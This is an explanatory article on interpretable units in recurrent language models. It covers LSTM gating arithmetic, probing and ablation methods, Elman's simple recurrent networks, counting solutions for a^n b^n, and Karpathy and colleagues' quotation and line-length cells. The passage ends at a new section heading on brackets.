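# Interpretable neurons in LSTMs and other recurrent language models

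## Recurrent language models and how their units are studied

A recurrent neural network is a function with learned weights that reads a sequence one item at a time and carries a vector of numbers from each step to the next. These networks were a standard way to model text for much of the 2010s, and the most common kind was the long short-term memory network, or LSTM. The transformer, introduced in 2017, gives each position in a text direct access to earlier positions. It has largely replaced recurrent networks, although Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, count newer designs such as Mamba and RWKV as relatives of the recurrent kind.

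A unit is one coordinate of the vector that a recurrent network carries from one step to the next. Many papers call it a "neuron" or "cell". Training sets the weights that determine a unit's activity, and no programmer assigns it a role. A unit counts as interpretable if its activity follows a property that a person can name, such as whether the text is inside a quotation. Researchers want to know how common such units are and whether the network's predictions depend on them.

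### Predicting the next item

A language model takes the beginning of a text and assigns a probability to every word, or every character, that could come next. *Syntactic Structure from Deep Learning* (Linzen and Baroni, 2020) gives the example of a sentence that begins *the children went outside to*. The next word in the training text is *play*, so training adjusts the model's weights to give *play* a higher probability.

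Character models work the same way with a smaller vocabulary. In *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks* (Karpathy, Johnson and Fei-Fei, 2015), each character enters as a vector with a 1 in that character's position and 0 everywhere else. The network combines this vector with its state from the previous step and produces one score per character, and the softmax function converts the scores into probabilities that sum to one. The loss at each step is the negative natural logarithm of the probability assigned to the character that came next, so a probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69 and a probability of 0.05 gives a loss of 3.0. Word models usually use embeddings instead, which are shorter, learned vectors that are similar for words used in similar contexts.

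The training text has no labels for quotations, subjects or sentiment. If the carried vector comes to hold information about them, it does so as a by-product of lowering the prediction loss. Because the model is trained to predict text, researchers can also test its grammar without further training, by checking whether it assigns a higher probability to *is* or *are* after a given subject.

### The simple recurrent network

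The simplest version updates its vector, the hidden state $h_t$, by one rule:

$$h_t = \tanh(W_x x_t + W_h h_{t-1} + b)$$

Here $x_t$ is the vector for the current item, $W_x$ and $W_h$ are matrices of learned weights, $b$ is a vector of learned offsets, and tanh squashes each coordinate to between −1 and 1. Another matrix turns $h_t$ into scores for the next item. The weights are the same at every step.

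Everything the network retains about the text so far has to pass through $h_t$, which Linzen and Baroni describe as a bottleneck. In principle, $h_t$ can still hold a lot of information. Lipton, Berkowitz and Elkan (2015) note in *A Critical Review of Recurrent Neural Networks for Sequence Learning* that $N$ units restricted to on and off could represent $2^N$ states, and actual units take continuous values.

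Learning to use that room is harder. Backpropagation through time trains the network by treating its steps as the layers of one very deep network with shared weights, and working backwards from each error to find how much every weight contributed. On a long text the full computation is impractical, so practitioners usually cut it off after a fixed number of steps, which is called *truncated* backpropagation through time. Karpathy and colleagues used 100 steps. In a common arrangement, the hidden state carries over across the cut and only the error signal stops there. A network can therefore carry information for longer than 100 steps, but no error signal directly trains it to do so. The truncated gradient is also a biased estimate of the full one, a problem that *Adaptively Truncating Backpropagation Through Time to Control Gradient Bias* (2019) addresses.

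Even within the window, the signal tends to fade or blow up. Lipton and colleagues illustrate this with a network that has a single recurrent unit. If the unit has no squashing function and its weight on its own previous value is $w$, an input affects the state $k$ steps later in proportion to $w^k$, and the error signal shrinks or grows by the same factor on its way back. Over a hundred steps, this factor is about 0.00003 for $w = 0.9$ and nearly 14,000 for $w = 1.1$. *On the difficulty of training Recurrent Neural Networks* (Pascanu, Mikolov and Bengio, 2012) proposed capping the size of the gradient to keep it from blowing up. Vanishing gradients are harder to fix, and they were the main reason for the LSTM.

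### The LSTM and its gates

Hochreiter and Schmidhuber introduced the LSTM in 1997. It carries two vectors forward, a cell state $c_t$ that stores and a hidden state $h_t$ that the rest of the network sees. In the form now standard, the updates are

$$c_t = f_t * c_{t-1} + i_t * g_t$$

$$h_t = o_t * \tanh(c_t)$$

where the star means multiplication coordinate by coordinate. The candidate value $g_t$ lies between −1 and 1 and is what the unit might write. The other three quantities are gates, each between 0 and 1. The input gate $i_t$ sets how much of the candidate enters the cell, the forget gate $f_t$ how much of the old value stays, and the output gate $o_t$ how much of the result shows in the hidden state. All four come from the current input and the previous hidden state through learned weights, so the same character can open a gate in one context and close it in another. Because the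 gates act on each coordinate separately, there is some reason to expect individual units to be meaningful.

Karpathy and colleagues remark that one could easily write down weights for a cell that records whether the text is inside a quoted string. The table traces such a cell over four characters, the word *hi* between two straight quotation marks. The gate values are rounded and chosen by hand, and both states start at zero.

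| Step | Character | $f$ | $i$ | $g$ | $c_t$ | $o$ | $h_t$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | quotation mark | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 1 | 0.76 |
| 2 | h | 0.9 | 0 | −0.6 | 0.90 | 0.1 | 0.07 |
| 3 | i | 0.9 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.81 | 1 | 0.67 |
| 4 | quotation mark | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.00 | 1 | 0.00 |

At step 1 the unit stores a 1. At steps 2 and 3 the input gate is closed, so the candidate values have no effect and the stored value leaks only a little. Step 4 has the same character as step 1 but the opposite effect, because the gates also depend on $h_3$, and a quotation mark that appears when the unit is already on must be a closing one. At step 2 the cell state is 0.90 while the hidden state is close to zero, so a researcher who plotted only $h_t$ would wrongly conclude that the unit had switched off.

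The leak in this example is quite fast. A forget gate held at 0.9 leaves 12% of the stored value after twenty characters, and one held at 0.99 leaves 82%. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) explains that the value passes unchanged to every later step when the forget gate is exactly 1 and the input gate is 0.

The same arithmetic explains why LSTMs retain information for longer than simple networks. As the error signal travels back along the direct path from $c_t$ to $c_{t-1}$, it is multiplied only by $f_t$, not by a weight matrix or the derivative of a squashing function. With a forget gate of 0.99, about 37% of the signal remains after a hundred steps. The original design had no forget gate, which is equivalent to fixing $f_t$ at 1. Gers and colleagues added the gate in 2000 so that a continuously running network could learn to clear its memory. An LSTM with low forget gates loses information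 as quickly as a simple network, but it has the advantage that training can set the rate of loss separately for each unit and context.

### Four kinds of evidence about a unit

The easiest way to check whether a unit in a trained LSTM behaves like the one in the table is to run text through the network, color each character by the unit's value, and inspect the result. *Neuron-level Interpretation of Deep NLP Models* (Sajjad, Durrani and Dalvi, 2021) lists the drawbacks: the judgment is subjective, a person cannot inspect every unit, a unit that responds to several unrelated things is hard to interpret, and a property spread over a group of units does not show up. Collecting the passages that activate a unit most strongly, or counting how often the unit is on inside quotations, makes the inspection more systematic, but the evidence is still correlational. For example, quoted passages in a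 novel probably contain more *I* and *you* than the narration does, so a unit that followed those words would look like a quotation unit on most pages.

A second approach starts from a property of the text, such as whether a position is inside a quotation. The researcher labels each position, records the network's activations there, and trains a simple classifier, called a probe or diagnostic classifier, to predict the label from the activations. The classifier can use all the units together, so it can find properties that no single unit encodes. High accuracy on new text shows that the activations contain the information in a form the classifier can extract.

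High accuracy is hard to interpret without a baseline, because a flexible classifier may do well by memorizing words, and even the activations of a network with random weights contain usable information. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) describes a safeguard from Hewitt and Liang, who train the same classifier on randomly assigned labels and subtract its accuracy from the accuracy on the real ones. A large difference suggests that the accuracy comes from information in the activations rather than from the classifier's capacity. Low accuracy does not show that the information is absent, since it may be in a form the classifier cannot use. The method can also only test properties that researchers have chosen and annotated in advance.

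Researchers also use the classifier's weights to rank units. Sajjad and colleagues explain that a penalty on the absolute size of the weights (L1) pushes most of them to zero and so selects a few specialized units, while a penalty on their squares (L2) favors spreading the weight over a group of units. Whether researchers find a property in three units or in thirty may therefore depend partly on the penalty they chose.

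The most important limit of classifiers is that they can detect a property the network doesn't use. If every weight leading from the unit in the table to the next-character scores and to other units were set to zero, the unit would still switch on and off with the quotation marks, because its connection to its own gates would be intact. A classifier would still read it with near-perfect accuracy, but the unit would have no effect on the network's predictions. Belinkov points out that early work with probes largely assumed that networks use the properties probes detect. The distinction between presence and use is now standard, and *What do your logits know?* (2026) describes probing as a measure of whether information is available, with causal use a separate matter. Unused information can also occur without such editing, since a property may correlate with another that helps prediction, or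 an earlier computation may leave traces that no later computation uses.

Testing whether a network uses a unit requires intervening on it. In ablation, researchers set the unit to zero and measure what the network then gets wrong. In clamping, they hold the unit at a chosen value while the network runs. If the unit drives predictions about quotations, holding it high in ordinary narration should raise the probability of a closing quotation mark. Roughly, ablation tests whether the network needs the unit, and clamping tests whether changing the unit is enough to produce the behavior. Barez and colleagues also require the intervention to be specific, so that it affects the behavior in question and leaves others alone. Without that control, a unit whose removal damages all of the network's predictions could be mistaken for a quotation unit.

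Interventions can also be ambiguous. If an ablation changes nothing, the unit may be irrelevant, or other units may hold the same information. Telling these cases apart would require ablating units in combination, and 500 units form 124,750 pairs and over 20 million triples. Zero may also be a value that the unit rarely takes in normal operation, so the errors could come more from the unusual state than from the lost information. In a recurrent network, an ablation at one step can also affect later steps. Setting $h_3$ to zero in the table would leave the cell state at 0.81, but the gates at step 4 would then treat the closing quotation mark as an opening one, and everything after it would count as quoted.

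Attribution divides the credit for a particular prediction among the inputs. A simple method takes the gradient of the output with respect to each input word or character, which estimates how much a small change in that input would alter the prediction. If the network assigns a high probability to a closing quotation mark, a large score on the opening mark forty characters back suggests that the prediction depends on it. The score does not show which units carried the information, but researchers can apply the same calculation to internal activations to trace the route. Barez and colleagues warn that different attribution methods can give different answers for the same prediction, so a map of scores is best treated as a hypothesis to test by ablation or clamping.

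### Codes, features and fixed points

A network can represent a property with a *local code*, which uses one unit or a few, or with a *distributed code*, which uses many. In a distributed code, no single unit carries much information about the property, so it has to be read from the whole pattern. Hinton and colleagues were already discussing distributed representations in 1986, and the question of which description fits comes up for almost every network in this field. A code can also fall between the two, as when a property is represented mostly by one unit and weakly by fifty others.

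A *feature* is a property that a network represents, and researchers usually take it to be a direction in the space of activations. A feature's strength is the sum of each unit's value multiplied by the corresponding coordinate of the direction. In a network with two units, if the direction is (0.6, 0.8), the state (0.6, 0.8) scores 1 and the state (0.8, −0.6) scores 0, though both units are active in both states. A feature has a local code in a single unit when its direction lies along that unit's axis. Barez and colleagues also require a feature to be causally relevant to the network's behavior, and they treat straight directions as a useful approximation that fails for some representations.

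*Superposition* is the representation of more features than there are units. Two units allow only two directions at right angles, but three features can share the plane if their directions are 120 degrees apart. The features then interfere with each other, so when one is fully present, each of the others reads as −0.5. In a space with hundreds of dimensions, a great many directions can be nearly at right angles, and the interference is much smaller. Under superposition, single units respond to several unrelated things. It is less safe to infer superposition from such mixed responses, since they can have other causes. Superposition in large language models remains a hypothesis.

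A *sparse autoencoder* is a second network that tries to undo such mixing. It takes an activation vector $h$ and rewrites it as a sum of directions from a learned dictionary, typically several times larger than the number of units, while training penalizes it for using many directions at once. In the standard form, training minimizes

$$\lVert h - Dz \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$$

where the columns of $D$ are the dictionary directions, $z$ holds the amount of each, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Unlike a probe it needs no labels, and a person interprets the directions afterwards. Training it twice from different random starting points can produce substantially different dictionaries, so its output is one workable decomposition among several.

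The last term comes from the mathematics of dynamical systems, which treats a network as a rule that moves a point through space. The update of any recurrent network has the form $h_t = H(h_{t-1}, x_t)$. For a constant input $x$, a *fixed point* is a state $h^*$ with $h^* = H(h^*, x)$, so a network that reaches it stays there. If nearby states move towards it, the fixed point is stable and can serve as a memory. The one-unit network $h_t = \tanh(2h_{t-1})$ has three fixed points. The one at 0 is unstable. A unit that starts at 0.1 moves away from it and settles near 0.96, while one that starts at −0.1 settles near −0.96. The unit can therefore store one yes-or-no fact indefinitely. But close to 0.96, each step shrinks any small difference to about 17% of its size. This shrinking makes the memory robust, but it also makes the error signal vanish during training. In an LSTM cell with its forget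 gate at 1 and its input gate at 0, by contrast, every value of $c$ is a fixed point, so the cell can hold a graded quantity such as a running count.

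## Hidden units in Elman's simple recurrent networks

Early neural models of language often took in a whole sequence at once, with a separate block of input units for each position. *Finding Structure in Time* (Elman, 1990) instead used a simple recurrent network, whose units take values between 0 and 1. Training sends the error back through only one time step, the shortest form of truncated backpropagation.

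One of Elman's first networks had only two hidden units. It read a stream of bits in which every third bit was 1 if the previous two differed and 0 if they matched. After 600 passes through 3,000 bits, its error dropped at every third position, where prediction was possible. One hidden unit was highly active when the inputs repeated and the other when they alternated, so both count as interpretable. In larger networks, Elman found that a single unit tended to help represent many things and might mean nothing in isolation, so he analyzed the whole hidden vector instead.

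### Word classes in averaged hidden states

The best-known simulation used 10,000 computer-generated sentences of two or three words, such as *woman smash plate*, drawn from a vocabulary of 29 nouns and verbs. Fifteen templates determined which kinds of noun could go with which kinds of verb. Each word was input as a vector with a single 1, so the vector for *woman* was no more similar to the one for *man* than to the one for *smash*. The sentences formed a stream of 27,354 words with no markers between sentences, which a network with 150 hidden units processed six times.

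Most sentence beginnings had several legal continuations, so even a perfect model could not have predicted the exact next word. Elman therefore calculated how often each word followed each beginning in the corpus and compared those frequencies with the network's outputs. The mean cosine between the two was 0.916, where 1 would mean identical proportions.

Elman then froze the weights, ran the corpus through the network again, and saved the hidden vector at every word. He averaged the vectors for each word, which gave 29 vectors, and used hierarchical cluster analysis to arrange them in a tree with similar vectors on neighboring branches. The main division separated nouns from verbs. Verbs were divided by whether they take a direct object, and nouns by whether they are animate, with smaller groups for humans, animals, food and breakable things.

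Elman credits Tony Plate with pointing out a weakness in averaging. A hidden vector depends heavily on the preceding words, and nouns of the same class tend to follow the same words, so their averages could be similar even in a network that had learned nothing. Elman responded by clustering all the individual occurrences, and no occurrence of a word landed in another word's branch. This is reassuring about the averages, but it doesn't fully answer Plate. Even in an untrained network, occurrences of the same word could have similar vectors because they share the current input, and words of the same class could have similar vectors because they share contexts. Running the same analysis on untrained weights would have been a more direct test.

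Elman also replaced *man* with *zog*, a word that was not in the training data, and ran the new sentences through the network with the weights still frozen. *Zog* took the position in the tree that *man* had held. Its input unit had never been active during training, so the weights leading from that unit had not changed, and the position can only have come from context. Elman presents this result as generalization to a new word, which seems fair, but it also shows how much the preceding words contribute to an averaged vector.

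### Number and embedding as paths

Elman (1991), in *Distributed Representations, Simple Recurrent Networks, and Grammatical Structure*, trained a network with 70 hidden units on sentences with relative clauses, such as *boys who Mary chases feed cats*. The vocabulary had 23 items, including *who* and an end-of-sentence mark. Pilot networks failed when they were trained on the full range of sentences from the start, so Elman began with simple sentences and raised the share of complex ones in steps to 75%. After *boys who Mary chases*, the trained network predicted a verb that agreed with *boys* rather than *Mary*.

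Elman used principal component analysis to find how the network carried information about whether the subject was singular or plural across the clause. It finds the direction along which the saved hidden vectors vary most, then the direction at right angles to it with the most remaining variation, and so on. Each direction is a weighted mixture of units. Plotting the hidden state's position along one of these directions after each word gives a path through the sentence.

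Elman compared *boy who boys chase chases boy* with *boys who boys chase chase boy*. On the second component, the paths separate at the first noun, stay apart through the identical words *who boys chase*, and converge at the main verb, after which number is irrelevant to the predictions. Components 1 and 11 together show depth of embedding. A simple clause traces a particular shape from subject to verb to object, a relative clause repeats it in a slightly displaced region, and a second relative clause inside the first is displaced again. The pattern became unreliable after about three levels.

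The paths are correlational evidence, since a direction with high variance does not necessarily affect the predictions. For example, Elman found that the same network's states distinguish the first relative clause from the second in *boy chases boy who chases boy who chases boy*, although the task never requires this distinction.

Elman chose not to plot single units because nothing guarantees that the important directions line up with them. But the paper does not compare the second component with the unit that best tracked number, so it does not show how widely that information was spread across the network.

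### Learning a finite-state grammar

A network that handles three levels of embedding has not necessarily learned recursion, because a finite-state machine, which has a fixed list of states and rules for moving between them, can handle any fixed depth if it has enough states. Servan-Schreiber, Cleeremans and McClelland (1991), in *Graded State Machines*, studied how closely a simple recurrent network resembles such a machine. They used a small grammar by the psychologist Arthur Reber, in which a string is formed by following arrows between nodes in a diagram and adding the letter on each arrow. Each of the five letters appears on two arrows, so the current letter alone does not determine what can follow.

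After training on 60,000 strings, a network with three hidden units accepted all of 20,000 new grammatical strings. It also accepted the 260 grammatical strings among 130,000 random ones and rejected the rest. After the first X in the string TXXVV, its hidden units had the values 0.74, 0.00 and 0.93, and it predicted S or X. After the second X, the values were 0.06, 0.09 and 0.99, and it predicted T or V. Cluster analysis grouped the hidden vectors by node of the grammar, then into smaller groups by the route taken to reach the node.

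This neat correspondence depended on having very few units. A network with 15 hidden units could do the same task, but its states for three of the nodes split into separate clusters according to the preceding letter. The split did not affect the predictions. In earlier work, the same researchers had found some information about the route even in untrained networks, because each state depends on the one before it.

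Servan-Schreiber and colleagues also tested memory across an interruption. Each string began and ended with the same letter, T or P, with a sequence from Reber's grammar in between. After 900,000 training strings, a network with 15 hidden units predicted the right final letter 75% of the time and the wrong one 6.3% of the time, and in the remaining cases it did not clearly favor either. The researchers then trained a new network on strings in which certain continuations in the middle were more common after T and others after P. This network predicted the final letter correctly every time, even on test strings without this difference.

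This happens because of how training shapes the intermediate states. If T and P require the same predictions throughout the middle, training pushes the two sets of states together and tends to erase the difference between them, but if the first letter matters even slightly to the predictions at each step, training preserves it. Servan-Schreiber and colleagues call the result "shading", in which the state mainly tracks the position in the middle stretch and the first letter shifts it a little. They suggest that natural language has the same property, since singular and plural subjects make different words likely in the clause that follows.

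### Counting with two fixed points

No finite-state machine can recognize all strings of the form $a^n b^n$, meaning some number of *a*'s followed by the same number of *b*'s, if $n$ has no limit. The number of *a*'s is unpredictable, but after the first *b* there must be $n-1$ more *b*'s and then a new string. In *Learning to count without a counter*, Wiles and Elman (1995) trained 20 networks with two hidden units each on strings up to $n = 11$. Both units oscillated, although Wiles and Elman had expected to find a unit whose activation rose or fell steadily with each *a*.

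Rodriguez, Wiles and Elman developed the explanation further in a 1999 paper. A counter with a single number $z$, adapted from Rodriguez and Wiles, in *Recurrent Neural Networks Can Learn to Implement Symbol-Sensitive Counting*, shows the principle:

$$\text{on } a:\; z \to 0.5z + 0.5 \qquad\qquad \text{on } b:\; z \to 2z - 1$$

(The published rule for *b* has a misprint, but the published values fit this one.) Starting from 0, the string *aaabbb* gives 0.5, 0.75, 0.875, 0.75, 0.5 and 0. Both rules have a fixed point at $z = 1$. The count is stored as the distance from this point, which each *a* halves and each *b* doubles. After $n$ of each, the distance is $0.5^n \times 2^n = 1$, so $z$ is back at 0. An output unit that responds when $z$ falls below 0.25 would predict the start of a new string at the right moment.

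A trained network has separate fixed points for the two letters, and the first *b* must move the state from near one to a matching distance from the other. Close to a fixed point, each step multiplies the deviation along a given direction by a roughly constant factor, called an eigenvalue. *Representing the Structure of a Simple Context-Free Language* (1995) gives the largest of these eigenvalues for four networks. The last column gives their product.

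| Longest $n$ learned | Factor per *a* | Factor per *b* | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.242 | 1.29 | 0.31 |
| 8 | 0.408 | 0.832 | 0.34 |
| 16 | −0.710 | −1.455 | 1.03 |
| 25 | −0.637 | −1.536 | 0.98 |

In the two networks that generalized, the contraction and the expansion nearly cancel. The minus signs mean that each step takes the state to the other side of the fixed point, which produces the oscillation. Ignoring the jump between the two points, a deviation of 1 in the third network becomes −0.71, 0.50 and −0.36 over three *a*'s, then 0.52, −0.76 and 1.10 over three *b*'s. Over 16 pairs, this small mismatch accumulates to a factor of about 1.7, slightly more than the effect of one expanding step. This may well be what limited the network to $n = 16$.

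Better matching should therefore extend the range. Wiles and Elman slightly adjusted the recurrent weights of one network by hand and raised its limit from $n = 21$ to $n = 85$. This is one of the few interventions in these early studies. It supports the general account, but it acts on the weights and does not show what each unit contributes.

Few networks found this solution, and further training could undo it. After two million training inputs, four of the 20 networks handled strings up to $n = 12$ and one reached 18. After three million, none got past 11. Many networks just predicted the letter they had last read. *Recurrent network learning AnBn* points out that this can be right about 85% of the time, so average accuracy is a poor test of counting. The memory also weakens on longer strings, because each step multiplies the deviation by −0.637. After 20 *a*'s, the deviation is about 0.0001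 of its original size, and Rodriguez and Wiles acknowledge that such a network cannot tolerate noise on arbitrarily long strings. An LSTM cell can avoid this shrinkage by adding a fixed amount at each step.

The individual units are harder to characterize. In Wiles and Elman's network, one unit did the contracting during the *a*'s and the other did the expanding during the *b*'s, so each had an identifiable role. But Rodriguez and Wiles later described the directions of contraction and expansion in that work as distributed among the hidden units. Blair and a coauthor found networks with other solutions, some using damped oscillation and others with states that spiral around fixed points.

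Rodriguez and Wiles then trained networks with five hidden units on a harder language, with strings such as *aaabbBBAAA*, where the network has to remember the number of *a*'s while it counts *b*'s. No network learned the whole training set, but the best one handled many strings longer than any in training. One of its units is easy to interpret because its activation was low in the first half of every string and high in the second. No unit encoded the number of *a*'s during the inner sequence, but that number affected where the state ended up after the last *B*, in a plane defined by two other units. A single network can have a local code for one property and a distributed code for another. *Simple Recurrent Networks Learn Context-Free and Context-Sensitive Languages by Counting*, which Rodriguez published in 2001, extends the analysis to other languages that require a network to copy and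 store a count.

### The case for distributed codes and the localist reply

These studies belong to connectionism, which models the mind with networks of simple units. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers became interested in connectionism because it promised an alternative to the view that the mind is something like a digital computer processing a symbolic language. Connectionists disagreed about what a unit should represent. In the localist models that Elman criticized in 1991, the designer gives each unit one meaning, such as *agent* or *subject*.

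Elman's main objection to localist models was that a sentence with several clauses has several subjects, and the designer can't know in advance how many subject units to provide. Any fixed number also sets a hard limit on how complex a sentence can be, whereas people's limits depend on content. A doubly embedded sentence about a university, an astronomer and a planet is easier to follow than one with the same structure about a mouse, a dog and a cat. Localist models also commit the designer to a list of linguistic categories that may be wrong. Distributed codes avoid these commitments and have much greater capacity. Servan-Schreiber and colleagues calculate that 15 units with four possible values each can form over a billion patterns.

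These are good arguments against assigning meanings by hand, but they don't show what training will produce. Elman's 1990 network had 150 hidden units for 29 words, and the 1991 network had 70 for 23 items. Both had more than enough units for each word to have its own, so a shortage of units can't explain a distributed code in either.

The psychologist Jeffrey Bowers defended local codes in *On the Biological Plausibility of Grandmother Cells* (2009). A grandmother cell is a hypothetical neuron that represents one person or thing. Bowers argued that connectionists had dismissed the idea too quickly, because recordings show that some neurons respond to very few of the stimuli presented. He also argued that a unit can respond to several things and still represent only one. In a localist model of reading, for example, the unit for *dog* becomes partly active for *dot* because the words share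 letters. Responses to several things are therefore weaker evidence for a distributed code than they first appear.

High selectivity is also weaker evidence for a local code because experimenters can present only a small sample of stimuli. Suppose a neuron responds to one in 200 of the things a person knows, or 50 out of 10,000. If researchers show 100 randomly chosen pictures, about 77% of such neurons that respond to any picture will respond to exactly one. They would look like grandmother cells in the experiment, even though each responds to 50 different things.

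Localists also argue that distributed patterns can become ambiguous when a network holds several items at once. Suppose four units represent *dog* as (1, 1, 0, 0), *cat* as (0, 0, 1, 1), *fish* as (1, 0, 1, 0) and *bird* as (0, 1, 0, 1). Adding *dog* to *cat* gives (1, 1, 1, 1), and so does adding *fish* to *bird*, so the sum does not reveal which pair is present. Using one unit per animal avoids this ambiguity. But a recurrent network need not simply add patterns. Elman's 1991 network, for example, keeps similar items apart by displacing the hidden states for embedded clauses, though only to a depth of about three.

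Interventions could have shown which description fits Elman's networks. If one unit encoded the number of the main subject, setting it to zero during the relative clause should disrupt the main verb's agreement, and ablating any other unit should have little effect. If many units shared the information, ablating any one of them should have little effect, but removing the second principal component should disrupt agreement. Elman reports neither test. The artificial grammars would also have limited what such tests could establish, because the grammars have at most a few dozen words and no exceptions to their rules. Natural text has a far larger vocabulary and many overlapping cues, and networks trained on it may distribute information across their units quite differently.

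## Cells for quotes, line length and brackets in character-level LSTMs

Karpathy and colleagues looked for interpretable cells in LSTMs trained on *War and Peace*, about 3.3 million characters of nearly plain English, and the Linux kernel, about 6.2 million characters of source code. They trained models with one, two or three layers, in which each layer takes the hidden states of the layer below as its input. The largest had about 1.3 million weights. For comparison, they also trained simple recurrent networks and gated recurrent units (GRUs), which have gates but no separate cell state.

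They then ran text through their best LSTMs and colored each character by tanh(*c*) for one cell at a time. One cell's value starts high on each line of the novel and falls slowly until the newline. Other cells turn on inside quotations, inside the condition of an *if* statement, or inside comments and strings. Another becomes more active as code indentation deepens.

The quotation cell stayed on through a passage of about 230 characters, although error signals reached back only 100 steps during training. Karpathy and colleagues suggest that such cells develop on shorter passages and then generalize to longer ones. This is plausible because a recurrent network applies the same weights at every step. If the gates preserve a value through the 80th character of a quotation, they will usually preserve it through the 200th.

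The paper does not report how many cells are interpretable, so its examples may be exceptional. It also reports no ablations, and plots of activations alone may not show whether a cell affects the output. For example, Hupkes, Veldhoen and Zuidema (2017), in *Visualisation and 'Diagnostic Classifiers' Reveal how Recurrent and Recursive Neural Networks Process Hierarchical Structure*, trained a GRU with 15 units to evaluate arithmetic expressions and plotted its activations in the same way. Two units changed sharply whenever the network had to switch between adding and subtracting. One of them clearly affected the predicted answer, but the other had almost no weight in the output layer. The second unit might still have influenced the answer through other units, but the plot could not show whether it did.

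### How one cell could track quotations or line length

The hand-built quotation cell described earlier used its gates to distinguish an opening mark from a closing one. In a simpler design, the gates depend only on the current character. A quotation mark sets the forget gate near 0 and the input gate near 1, and every other character does the reverse. The output gate stays at 1, and the candidate value is $g_t = \tanh(-5h_{t-1})$. With ideal gates, the update is

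$$\text{on a quotation mark:}\; c_t = \tanh(-5h_{t-1}) \qquad\qquad \text{on any other character:}\; c_t = c_{t-1}$$

In this example, the cell holds −1 outside a quotation and +1 inside. Its output $h$ is the tanh of that value, and each quotation mark sets the cell to tanh(−5$h$). Outside a quotation, $h$ is tanh(−1), or −0.76, so an opening mark changes the cell to tanh(3.8), which is almost exactly 1. At the closing mark, $h$ is 0.76, and the cell returns to −1. The factor of 5 restores the value to full strength each time. With a factor of 1, the stored value would fade to 0.64, −0.51 and 0.44 after successive marks.

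Real gates never quite reach 0 or 1, and this cell is sensitive to the difference. Between marks, the candidate always has the opposite sign to the stored value, so a slightly open input gate shrinks that value, as does a forget gate slightly below 1. A stored 1 falls to about 0.01 after 100 characters if both gates miss their ideal values by 0.01, but is still 0.59 after 230 characters if they miss by 0.001. This kind of cell could therefore keep track of a quotation as long as the one in the paper, but only if its gates were very close to 0 or 1.

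The toy cell would also fail on a speech that runs over several paragraphs. In English novels, each paragraph of such a speech often begins with a quotation mark, but only the last ends with one, so the cell would switch off at the start of the second paragraph. Plotting the trained cell's activation on such passages would help show whether it flips at every mark or also uses other information, such as the newline.

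A line counter is even simpler. At a newline, the forget gate is 0, the input gate is 1 and the candidate is close to 1, which resets the cell to 1. At every other character, the forget gate is 1, the input gate is 0.1 and the candidate is −1/7, so the cell loses 1/70. It reaches 0.5 after 35 characters and 0 after 70, roughly the length of a line in the *War and Peace* file. The network must also combine this value with other information, because a line can end only between words.

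A cell's value could also decline slowly by leaking. With a forget gate of 0.97 and nothing written, a stored 1 falls to 0.12 after 70 characters. The two versions would look similar in a colored plot, but the leaking cell is less useful near the end of the line because it falls by only 0.02 between the 65th and 70th characters, compared with 0.07 for the cell that subtracts a fixed amount. The published plot does not show which method the trained network uses.

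### Evidence from predictions and gates

If the network uses such cells, it should predict newlines and closing marks better than a model without long memory. Karpathy and colleagues tested this by comparing LSTMs with a 20-gram model, which predicts the next character from counts of what followed the preceding 20 characters in the training text. Their best LSTMs had an average loss of 1.082 on *War and Peace* and 0.840 on the Linux code, while the 20-gram model had 1.195 and 0.889.

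The overall gap between the LSTM and the count-based model is weak evidence of long memory. On *War and Peace*, the count-based model reached a loss of 1.194 with seven characters of context, and the next thirteen did not lower it. Most strings of 20 characters are too rare for their counts to be informative, so the LSTM could have reached a lower loss by making better use of the same 20 characters.

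The results for particular characters are more informative. In the workshop version of the paper, Karpathy and colleagues list the ten characters on which each model had the largest advantage. For *War and Peace*, the LSTM's list begins with the carriage return (which ends a line), the space and the quotation mark. For the Linux code, it includes the closing brace, the closing parenthesis, the tab and the semicolon. The carriage return is the most convincing case because, once a line is more than 20 characters long, the 20-gram model has almost no information about its length. The LSTM's advantage there probably comes from tracking position. The result for quotation marks is harder to interpret because the average combines opening and closing marks.

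In the Linux code, a closing brace may come tens or hundreds of characters after its matching opening brace. Karpathy and colleagues grouped closing braces by this distance and compared the average probability that the LSTM and the 20-gram model assigned to them. Up to 20 characters, the LSTM was only slightly better. Beyond that, the 20-gram model stayed at a roughly constant baseline, while the LSTM's advantage grew markedly up to about 60 characters and then slowly shrank. This is good evidence that the LSTM uses information from more than 20 characters back, but it doesn't show that a brace cell carries that information, because a cell that tracks indentation would also help predict where a block ends.

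Karpathy and colleagues also measured how often each gate was above 0.9 or below 0.1. Several forget gates were above 0.9 almost all the time, and the paper describes their cells as nearly perfect integrators. No forget gate was consistently below 0.1, so no cell consistently discarded its previous state. The researchers could not explain why gates in the first layer spent much less time in either range than gates in the other layers.

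The threshold of 0.9 is too low to establish long memory, however, because a cell whose forget gate is just above 0.9 still loses its stored value quickly. The paper also does not report whether the quotation or line cells are among those with open forget gates. Setting the line cell to zero and checking whether the LSTM lost its advantage on carriage returns would have directly tested whether the cell shown in the plots contributes to those predictions.

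### Names the network failed to reuse

The same networks were poor at another kind of long-range dependence. In Karpathy and colleagues' example, *Jon yelled at Mary but Mary couldn't hear him*, an LSTM that failed to predict the letters of the first *Mary* would almost always fail on the second, with nearly the same pattern of errors. A person who had just read the name would find it much easier to guess.

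The researchers counted a character as an error if the model had given it a probability below 0.5. The best LSTM made about 140,000 errors on 330,000 characters of *War and Peace*. They first removed the 18% of errors that a model with up to nine characters of context could have avoided. Another 6% were in words that had appeared recently in the text, not counting errors on first letters. These shares depend on the order in which the researchers removed each type of error, so they only roughly measure each type's importance.

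A larger network mostly improved local predictions and did not do much better on this type of error. The smallest LSTM, with about 50,000 weights, made 44,000 more errors than the best one, which had 26 times as many weights, but 36,000 of those extra errors could have been fixed with short context.

Reusing a name is probably harder for an LSTM than tracking a quotation. A single yes-or-no value is enough to track any quotation, but to reuse a name the network has to store a particular sequence of letters, recognize when it begins again and retrieve the letters in order. Karpathy and colleagues suggested letting the model attend to recent text as it makes predictions, which is close to what transformers later did.

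### Brackets in other recurrent networks

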